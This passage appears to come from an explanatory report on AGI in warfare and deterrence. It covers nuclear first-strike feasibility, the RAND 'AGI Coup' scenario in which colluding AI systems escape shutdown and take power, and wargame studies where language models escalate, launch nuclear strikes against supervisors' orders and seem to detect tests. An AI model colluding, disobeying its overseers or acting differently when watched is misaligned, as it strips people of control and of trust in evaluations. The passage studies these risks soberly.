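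However, the model assumes that every unit can find and hit any enemy, whereas most of those 10,000 drones would be out of range or in one another's way. When each side fires blindly into an area, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit, so its strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square. A side outnumbered two to one then needs only twice the effectiveness per unit to be evenly matched, and a $1 million aircraft is worth its price if it is 100 times as good as a $10,000 drone. The model also ignores the fact that real armies hide and disperse. Weisiger notes that massing forces in one place, which the square law seems to favor, invites their destruction.

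Effectiveness also changes over time. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Drones of a single design are likely to share a weakness, and if a new jammer disabled nine-tenths of a swarm, the square law implies that the swarm would lose 99% of its strength. The basic model also leaves out reinforcements, although Weisiger expects AGI-equipped armies to struggle with resupply.

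Fearon guesses that if several states had AGI, defenders would gain more than attackers, because better surveillance and targeting most endanger whoever has to cross open ground. A state that got AGI first could still win territory. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AGI-guided missiles might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be most vulnerable.

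### Could AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons weaken the link between military strength and safety. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade because North Korea has a second-strike capability, the ability to hit back with nuclear weapons after an attack. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how strongly each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as military strength.

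To escape this, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons before anyone could launch them, or stop practically all of them in flight. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make a combination of the two possible. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks such an attack has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten.

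Submarines are the hardest targets. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine. Satellites that send out pulses of light could find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both methods give only a temporary position, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine from then on. The radar satellites could also find mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Missile silos don't move, so accurate missiles could destroy them, and missiles fired from submarines on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the attack. Greater accuracy would also allow smaller warheads, and Pimpale estimates that the attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. He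 fears that leaders would find such an attack easier to accept.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is not economical. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missile still cost $1 million, continuing to build interceptors would be worthwhile.

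That example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, though, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult on his own figures. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28 to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of about two or three. The rest of the money goes on manufacturing and launches. Pimpale replies that much of that spending is also on office work, and that parts are expensive largely because companies make so few of them. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Large savings therefore seem plausible, but he hasn't shown that they would be large enough.

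Fearon thinks the attack would remain too uncertain whatever it cost, because thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned on the same day, and nobody could rehearse it. As a rough illustration, if an attacker had to destroy 200 submarines, launchers and other targets, and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 13%. To raise that to 90%, it would need a chance of about 99.95% for each target, and would have to know that it had reached that figure. Missile defence would reduce the success rate required, because it could intercept some of the weapons that survived the first strike, but a single warhead that got through could destroy a city.

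The defender would also respond. Fearon mentions several ways of doing so:

- It could add decoys, so that the attacker has many more objects to track.
- It could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships, as Fearon's colleague Andrew Lim suggested to him.
- It could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or nuclear torpedoes such as Russia's Poseidon, which no missile shield would stop.
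- It could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Drug smugglers get large quantities past the authorities, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

One can always reply that AGI would see through the decoys and catch the smugglers. Fearon likens this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, discussing policy is pointless because no policy would help. He concedes that deterrence would fail if AGI could control minds, but so would everything else, and he doesn't expect AGI to have this power.

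Pimpale's best answer is that a state lagging in AI might pay more for each new silo than its rival pays to neutralise it, so an ordinary arms race would bankrupt the defender. This is a serious problem for expensive countermeasures such as new submarines, but much less of one for cheap ones such as decoys and smuggled bombs. His article doesn't discuss smuggling. Fearon has the better case on the narrow question of whether AGI could make a disarming attack safe for the attacker, because the attacker has to succeed almost everywhere, while the defender needs only one method that works.

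The attacker would also have to stay well ahead in AI for the years it would take to build satellites, interceptors and underwater drones. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation only in 2028. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, puts China only two to three months behind the United States in the most advanced models and argues that no single threshold in AI gives a decisive advantage. A gap that short would close long before the satellites were in place, though it could widen if AI began to speed up AI research.

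The transition would still be risky. Hidden bombs in foreign cities might preserve deterrence, but they would also create a constant risk of accidents and theft. Fearon accepts that a race to restore deterrence would be costly and dangerous, and he worries even more that AGI could help terrorists make biological weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A state might attack early because it feared that a rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if the rival never could.

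### From capability to political results

Armed force is only one way in which AGI could change the balance between states. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, leaving aside whether it will arrive. Stokes identifies five mechanisms. AGI could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give a state more influence over what people around the world read and believe, and create new military capabilities. It could also go wrong on a large scale, through misalignment or loss of control, and have further political effects as societies react to the changes it brings.

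Stokes mainly argues that AGI would not automatically make any country dominant. The system would have to perform particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which he thinks would sometimes be unworkable. A navy that is short of ships, for example, would gain little from a million AI analysts. Losing control of the system could even leave the first country to build AGI weaker than before. Stokes describes his method as informed speculation, so his report is more useful as a list of conditions for dominance than as evidence that they won't be met.

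Countries may also find it hard to tell who is ahead. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may be hard to distinguish if AGI arrives gradually or unnoticed. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian news report on his work, he considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear weapons programme, because chips, data centres and skilled engineers all have civilian uses. This uncertainty would make a lead harder to exploit. A government can hardly use AGI to threaten a rival that doesn't believe the system exists, and proving that it does might mean revealing how it works.

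Most wars are also limited. Governments fight for particular aims and commit only part of what they have, so the side with better technology can lose because it cares less. The United States was far stronger than the Taliban, but it left Afghanistan in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Weisiger argues that America failed to impose the government it wanted there and in Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. He doubts that better propaganda from an AGI would have solved the problem, since no message, however well worded, will persuade people to act against their core interests. People might resist more fiercely if they suspected that an AGI had written the message.

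AGI might weaken this objection in one respect. Voters tire of distant wars partly because soldiers die in them. A government that sent machines could fight longer before the public turned against the war, so political will might stop being the limit it was in Afghanistan. Machines would be less useful for building a government that local people accept. A conqueror who only wanted the land, or who was content to rule by surveillance and fear, would not need such a government, so the lesson of Afghanistan applies best to countries that want something from the people they defeat.

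### When the AI systems are the great power

All of these arguments assume that AGI has an owner who stays in charge. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, drops that assumption in one of its eight scenarios. The scenarios draw on existing research and 26 interviews, and they differ in how many actors develop AGI and in who gains power as a result.

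| Scenario | Who leads development | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | Defence keeps pace with attack, and the United States and its allies move ahead |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China | Both build roughly equal AGI, and America loses its clear military edge |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | AGI spreads out of control and all states become weaker |
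| The Corked Bottle | Several countries | An accident leads to a treaty that slows AGI, but both great powers cheat |
| The New '90s | The United States | Rivals fall more than a year behind, and America decides who gets access |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | China gains influence by exporting surveillance technology, while America turns inward |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | A coalition controlled by AGI systems becomes the dominant geopolitical actor |
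| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States | China fears permanent decline and may use force, perhaps over Taiwan |

The New '90s scenario comes closest to giving a state a decisive advantage. It requires AI to favour attack over defence, rivals to stay well behind and the American government to keep the technology under control. In Cold War 2, both sides spend heavily on AGI and end up about level. Readers can't infer likelihood from the number of scenarios on each side, because Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their potential impact and deliberately included improbable ones. They interviewed mainly AI experts, which they acknowledge may have led them to emphasise technical factors over others.

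In The AGI Coup, companies and armies adopt AGI quickly because the cautious ones fall behind. The systems develop their own goals, coordinate with one another and become so essential that people cannot turn them off, even after noticing that something is wrong. Pavel and colleagues list what this would require. Capable AI systems would have to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and human oversight and technical safeguards would have to fail. The systems would also have to collude effectively, on a far larger scale than any experiment had shown when the report appeared. Finally, they would have to be able to overthrow governments, though Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how. They call this possibility difficult to assess.

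Nuclear deterrence would offer less protection against a coalition of AI systems than against a state, because it works by threatening cities and the coalition would have none of its own. The coalition would need data centres and power stations, which people could bomb, but by then hospitals, banks and armies might also depend on them. Fearon's argument doesn't cover such a coalition, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as independent actors.

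## How do AI systems decide when they are given command?

In simulated crises, language models often threaten to use nuclear weapons, and their decisions can change when someone sets a deadline or asks the same question again. The evidence comes mostly from simulations because no government has said that it lets an AI system command its forces in war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officers are more likely to ask an AI system for advice than to give it command, but the advice could still shape a war if they usually follow it.

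### Early wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented countries. Each turn, the models chose actions such as sending a message, negotiating a trade agreement, launching a cyberattack or using nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times in each of three scenarios. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally took very violent actions.

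Those models are long out of date. The same summary describes a 2025 study of 12 newer ones. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not make the models safer.

Neither experiment shows how people would have played, which makes it hard to tell a reckless model from a difficult crisis. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people with models in 2024 by giving 214 national security experts and several language models the same kind of US–China crisis, with no nuclear options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and depended heavily on details of the scenario.

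### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three more recent models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own move and then privately chose what to do, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

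| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it at least threatened an all-out nuclear attack | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Deliberate choices of all-out nuclear war | None | None | One |

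In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear strikes, which are limited attacks short of all-out war. Nuclear threats and attacks made the other side de-escalate only about a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under a deadline. Without one, it usually held back, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. When the scenario set a date after which defeat would be final, it used nuclear weapons in every game. Payne suggests that training to avoid harmful answers made it restrained, but only up to a point. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

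The outcome also depended on which model was in charge. When Claude Sonnet 4 played itself, the two sides used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but when they were higher it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

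The game's rules explain some of this aggression. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a side won outright once it gained enough. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a model could win by launching an all-out attack alone. A model that escalated may simply have been playing well, and one that made concessions would have been giving up territory. Payne's finding that opponents punish restraint therefore partly reflects how he designed the game.

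Payne also added random accidents to the games, which could replace a chosen action with a more violent one but never a milder one. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected to this rule in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of an accident. In one of these games, it announced and chose a limited nuclear campaign, which the accident turned into all-out war. Payne describes the attack as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but the attack is weak evidence of deception if the model chose what it had announced.

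In *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), King's College London described the results less carefully than the paper did, writing that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. That figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which could be as mild as putting forces on alert.

### Asking the same question five times

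A much larger test found far fewer nuclear attacks. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them crises that could escalate. They varied which country the model advised and sometimes added a sentence, such as one saying the country's survival was at stake. They gave each version to eight models five times, shuffling the possible answers, and collected about 380,000 responses.

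In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of responses that recommended either a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include at least one. Payne's rules probably explain much of the remaining gap, since escalating could gain a model territory in his games but not in a multiple-choice question.

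More worrying, the models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the answer was typical. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. An army could reduce that randomness to get more repeatable answers, but that wouldn't make them better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was the most consistent model in the crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

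The models' choices also depended on which country they advised. They chose nuclear threats or attacks 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. This gap may reflect countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese, which is harder to justify.

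A model's behaviour in a crisis also does little to predict its behaviour in peacetime. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, but it refused to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven models. But the answer format exaggerates such refusals. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time proposed conditional cooperation. The researchers didn't put the questions to human experts, who might also disagree with one another.

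### What a simulated crisis can show

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), Panda, a nuclear policy researcher, and Reddie, a wargaming expert, warn against reading too much into such games. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that from a game between language models we learn about the models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. This is a good objection to replacing human players with AI, but it is less of a problem for anyone who wants to know what an AI system would do in command.

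Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible explanation for the escalation. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires rivals to believe them. They express their doubts in private meetings, which are missing from the models' training data. If this is right, better training material might make models more restrained. Panda and Reddie admit that they can't be sure how much each of these influences affects the models.

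A simulation can show that a model is capable of something, such as ignoring an order not to launch. Researchers can also change one detail at a time to find out what makes that behaviour more likely. They can't use a simulation to measure how often the model would do the same in a real crisis, partly because the model may detect that nothing is at stake. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment in national security, reports that in some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more, so tests may make models look safer than they are. Wargames could instead make models look more dangerous than they are, since a model that detects it is in a game has less reason to avoid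 a nuclear attack.

### Would a machine strategist think like a person?

In a 2018 book, Payne predicted that AGI would fight in unfamiliar ways. According to a review from Air University Press, he gave three reasons: AGI would lack the survival instinct that evolution gave people, it would not share people's need to behave socially, and it would look for a perfect solution where people usually settle for one that is good enough. For instance, a tired general may accept the first plan that seems workable, while a machine might reject it for a slightly better plan that its owners would find shocking.

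The models in Payne's 2026 games reasoned in a more familiar way, presumably because they had learned from human writing. They considered their reputations, their opponents' likely beliefs and the risk of looking weak. In his Engelsberg Ideas essay *Will machines make strategy?*, Payne describes a model that assessed Vladimir Putin's personality and disagreed with part of the analysis by Fiona Hill, a leading American expert on Russia.

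Unlike world leaders, who have avoided any nuclear attack since 1945, the models treated limited nuclear strikes as a normal way to put pressure on an opponent, though they were unwilling to wage all-out war. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers the possibility that human restraint is weaker than it looks and that no crisis has yet tested it hard enough to show this.

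His earlier prediction may still come true. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a system that learned strategy mainly this way might depend less on human habits. But if the argument about instrumental convergence is right, it might resist being switched off even without a survival instinct.

### Can AI draft a workable military plan?

Planning is a common job for military officers, and AI systems have competed directly with people at it. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments, called DASH, in which software and human teams worked out how to respond to problems in an air battle. A general involved in the programme said that in one comparison, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. However, some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked.

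The Air Force reported better results later in the series. In one experiment, the software made mistakes about as often as people did. In another, the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans to be workable, compared with 48% of the human plans, which took about 19 minutes. That comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against people in general. The problems were also much narrower than the ones a commander faces in a war, where it may be unclear what the government wants to achieve.

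Even so, the software produces plans far faster than an officer could review them. At ten plans every eight seconds, it would produce 4,500 in an hour, and an officer who spent one minute on each would need 75 hours to read them. In practice, the officer would look at the few plans that the software ranked highest, so the software would have made most of the decision by choosing which ones to show.

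### Accepting the machine's advice

People who work with such software may also accept its advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst.

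People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short training course could make officers more likely to trust an AI system too much, if it left them familiar with the system but unaware of how it fails. The participants were members of the public who faced no real danger, so the size of the effect may differ among soldiers, who have more training but less time.

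Automation bias makes the wargame results more relevant because a language model can influence military decisions even if it has no power to launch missiles. If it regularly lists a nuclear threat among the sensible options, and busy officers regularly accept its lists, leaders will consider nuclear threats more often. Requiring a person to approve every attack gives little protection if that person approves whatever the system recommends.

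### Imagining a combat aircraft run by AGI

No experiment with current models can show how an AGI would behave in charge of a weapon, so researchers have to imagine one. Few had tried by 2020. That year, McLean, Read and colleagues searched three databases for journal articles on the dangers of AGI and found only 16 that met their criteria (*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, 2021). Eight were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed existing laws or safety standards, and one was a survey.

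McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six groups: AGI escaping human control, AGI with unsafe goals, unsafe AGI built in a race to be first, AGI with poor ethics, inadequate management, and threats to humanity's existence. Most of the articles they reviewed didn't specify the AGI's abilities or job, which makes the risks hard to assess. None looked at defence, although nine of the 45 AGI projects in an earlier survey had military connections. The review excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where much of the research on AI safety appears, so it isn't a good measure of how much thought people had given the subject.

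Several of the same researchers then examined an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by AGI. Salmon, Baber and colleagues used two methods from the study of accidents. In Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes, analysts map everything from a system's overall purpose down to its equipment and ask what would happen if each item failed. In Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork-Broken Links, they map the connections between tasks, people and machines and ask what would happen if each connection broke, for example if the aircraft stopped sending its observations to its controllers.

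The researchers found five categories of risk:

- **Sub-optimal performance:** the aircraft does its job badly, for instance by missing its target.
- **Goal alignment:** it pursues its goals at the expense of other things that matter, such as the safety of civilians.
- **Super-intelligence:** it becomes so capable that people can no longer manage it.
- **Over-control:** one part of the system restricts the others too much.
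- **Enfeeblement:** people come to rely on the aircraft and lose the ability to do without it.

Armed forces already have procedures that can deal with most of the performance risks, but goal alignment and super-intelligence are new to conventional safety management. Salmon and colleagues judged these two risks the most critical in an earlier paper on the same type of aircraft, *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022). Their methods are useful for finding ways a system could fail, but not for estimating how likely each one is. The methods also depend on the analysts' map of the system, and nobody can be sure what that map should include because the machine doesn't exist.

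### Why misalignment is worse than unreliability

In 1991 a timing error in the software of an American Patriot missile battery stopped it from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Engineers could find that error in the code, but they can't do the same with a neural network, the type of system behind today's language models, because what it learns from data is spread across as many as trillions of numbers instead of being written line by line as rules.

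CNAS argues that misalignment adds to this problem. Suppose an army trains a targeting system to find enemy vehicles, but the enemy travels in convoys in every exercise, so the system might learn to look for convoys instead. It would pass every test, because both goals produce the same results until the army uses the system near a road full of refugees. A system that was just bad at detecting vehicles would probably have failed in testing, when it was easier to fix.

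Better technology would help the system with poor vision, but it would make the misaligned one more dangerous, because it would find refugee convoys faster and from further away. The misaligned system's errors would also add up because it keeps working towards the wrong result, whereas an unreliable system's mistakes are random and it can sometimes correct them. If the misaligned system were capable enough, it might resist correction.

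An unreliable system can be worse than a misaligned one. A logistics program that slightly prefers one supplier does less harm than a missile battery that fails at random. CNAS also acknowledges that models have misbehaved more severely in experiments than in real use so far. The argument becomes stronger as systems become more capable and armed forces give them more access, because a capable system can do more damage before anyone notices that its goal is wrong.

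War may also make misalignment more likely to surface. Enemies try to create situations that are new to a system, which is when a wrongly learned goal becomes apparent. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an army needs them to keep secrets, deceive the enemy and sometimes help kill people. The model would have to do these things when permitted and only then, which CNAS considers much harder to train. The US Department of Defense's January 2026 AI strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

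CNAS recommends that agencies test whether their safeguards would contain a model working against them. It also warns against rejecting a model just because its written reasoning reveals bad intentions, since developers might then train models to hide them. For sensitive uses, it suggests buying from at least two developers, so that one model can check another. In the case of the convoys, this would help only if the second model had learned from different exercises.

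## Can people keep control of armed force?

People can probably keep control of military decisions that take hours, such as whether to bomb a bridge, if their governments want them to. Decisions that take seconds, such as whether to shoot down an incoming missile, are much harder for people to control. Analysts disagree about how much of a future war would consist of such fast decisions, and about whether a state that insisted on human approval would lose to one that didn't.

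### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a warship has a system that detects incoming missiles and launches interceptors at them. With a human in the loop, the system can't launch anything until an officer approves it. With a human on the loop, the system launches by itself, but an officer watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, it launches and nobody can intervene. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself, has been in service since 1980.

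Now suppose missiles flying at 300 metres per second appear over the horizon, 24 kilometres away. They will hit the ship in 80 seconds. An interceptor has to leave at least 20 seconds before that, so the officer has one minute. If she needs ten seconds to check that each object isn't an airliner, she can approve six launches. If 30 missiles arrive together, the ship won't fire at the other 24. Moving her onto the loop lets the system fire at all 30, but she can still check only six, so she has no real control over the rest. Four more officers could check the other 24. But missiles four times as fast would arrive in 20 seconds, which would leave no time to approve a launch, however many officers there were.

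In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the battery's software misclassified the aircraft as a missile. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide and little information besides the software's classification.

Human approval can also become a formality when no incoming attack forces a quick decision. Lacey (2026), a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, mentions the case of an Israeli system called Lavender in *Humanity's Last Order*. Early in the Gaza war, it reportedly identified people to attack so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each one. The army could have slowed down, because the pace depended on how many targets the software produced and how many the army wanted to strike.

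More time would not eliminate automation bias or help an officer whose information was wrong from the start. Daitzman's *When a Guess Becomes a Target* describes targeting as a chain in which someone gathers intelligence, summarises it, ranks the risks and finally authorises an attack. If a language model wrote the summary from an outdated map, the officer would read a clear, confidently worded but wrong account of the target, and her signature would not correct it. To check the system properly, she would need some information that didn't come from it.

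### Could a war outrun people?

Lacey expects AGI to make the decisive battles of a future war too fast for people to control. He argues that armed forces that keep people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. In his scenario, thousands of swarms attack at once, each with thousands of drones. Some drones fly ahead to draw fire and report where it came from. If a swarm of 10,000 has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones on the first, a command agent reassigns the other 9,000, and a higher-level agent can send more from another region. By the time a person had understood one of these decisions, the system would have made thousands more.

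Before the operation, people would write down the "commander's intent", its aims and limits. This document would be the commander's last order to the system, and Lacey thinks it might run to tens of thousands of pages.

Zweibelson imagines a war that people could not follow. In his opening story, an American AGI takes over the country's defences in 2030, a Chinese AGI treats this as a threat, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. The survivors don't know which side won. He calls such a conflict "phantasmal". It might also work by flooding a society with convincing falsehoods until its people no longer know what is real or that they are at war. In an earlier essay, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, he suggested that the battlefield might become untenable for human cognition.

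The story is fiction, and it gives the machines almost unlimited powers. But Zweibelson also asks how a state that refuses to let AGI run its forces could compete with one that allows it, a question that doesn't depend on those powers.

Lacey's answer has a gap. He wants people to keep the decision to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he also wants military systems to defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacks first. Such a system would have to judge for itself whether an attack had begun, so it could respond to a false alarm. The danger would be small if the system could only shoot down incoming missiles, but much greater if "defence" included the massive cyberattacks that Lacey expects in the first seconds of a war, since a false alarm on one side would then cause a real attack on the other.

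The commander's intent is also less of a human order than it sounds. Lacey expects teams of people and AI systems to write the 30,000-page document together and keep updating it. Reading it at two minutes a page would take 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, so no commander could have read all of the current version.

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) draw on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who thought a good commander could grasp a confusing situation at a glance. They warn that officers, who develop this ability through practice and keep it through experience, lose it if they routinely defer to a machine. Lacey says staff officers will need to understand war better than any staff before them, but his system would take away much of the experience that could teach them. Exercises and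 simulators might replace some of it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry that if commanders all rely on similar models, nobody is likely to notice what those models miss.

An officer who runs AI agents as a hobby gives a different reply in War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. He proposes that commanders treat agents like subordinates and test them on real missions before trusting them. Testing makes sense because capable models can fail at easy tasks. In all six attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that takes people 30 hours, but it twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An army that acted instantly but sometimes failed at trivial things might well lose to a slower one, and Lacey concedes that AGI systems may prove brittle.

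The officer also wants commanders to be responsible for every risk their agents take. This would give commanders a reason to be careful, but not control over the agents. A court can punish a commander for what a swarm did even if he could not have stopped it.

Lacey is probably right about missile defence and fights between swarms, but he goes too far when he extends the argument to whole campaigns. A supervisor on the loop causes no delay until she intervenes, and she may be preventing a disaster when she does. His own example of speed also leaves more time for human review than he suggests. He credits Maven, the American military's targeting software, with helping to plan and carry out over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. At that rate, about one strike every four minutes, 15 teams working round the clock could have spent an hour on each.

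### The race to delegate

States might stop requiring human approval for attacks even if all of them would prefer to keep it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether their weapons need a person's approval before attacking. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
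|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops approval** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If only one state drops approval, it gets 4 because its forces react faster, and its rival gets 0. If both drop it, neither is faster and both risk their machines starting or widening a war by mistake, so each gets only 1.

A does better by dropping approval, whatever B chooses. If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A gets 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. The same is true for B, so both states drop approval and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. A promise to keep approval doesn't solve this, because each state would gain by breaking it.

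Verification could. Suppose B has a probability *p* of discovering that A has dropped approval in time to do the same. A's expected payoff from cheating is then

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

which is no better than 3 once *p* reaches one-third. With these payoffs, inspectors would need to catch only a third of cheats in time to make mutual restraint stable. They could not guarantee it, because a state that expects its rival to drop approval still does best by dropping it too.

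Repeated play also helps. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each keeps approval until the other drops it, then drops it for good. Let δ be the weight a state gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping approval forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while dropping it is worth 4 this year and 1 in every later year, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping approval is at least as good if δ is one-third or more, so even a fairly short-sighted state would keep it. If cheating stays hidden for *k* years, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. A state must then value next year at about 69% of this year if cheating takes three years to discover, and at about 90% if it takes ten.

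Both remedies are weaker in practice. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after inspectors leave. Repeated play works only if there is a next round, and if the first battles decide the war, as Lacey expects, a state that drops approval just before them may never face retaliation.

The payoffs are also assumptions. If dropping approval alone were worth only 2, because the machines hit the wrong targets or provoked wars nobody wanted, each state would do best to keep approval as long as the other did. Generals who believed their AI systems were unreliable would therefore have a selfish reason to keep approval. Nuclear deterrence may also make the dilemma less severe, because it could make losing a drone battle less dangerous.

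### What armies already use

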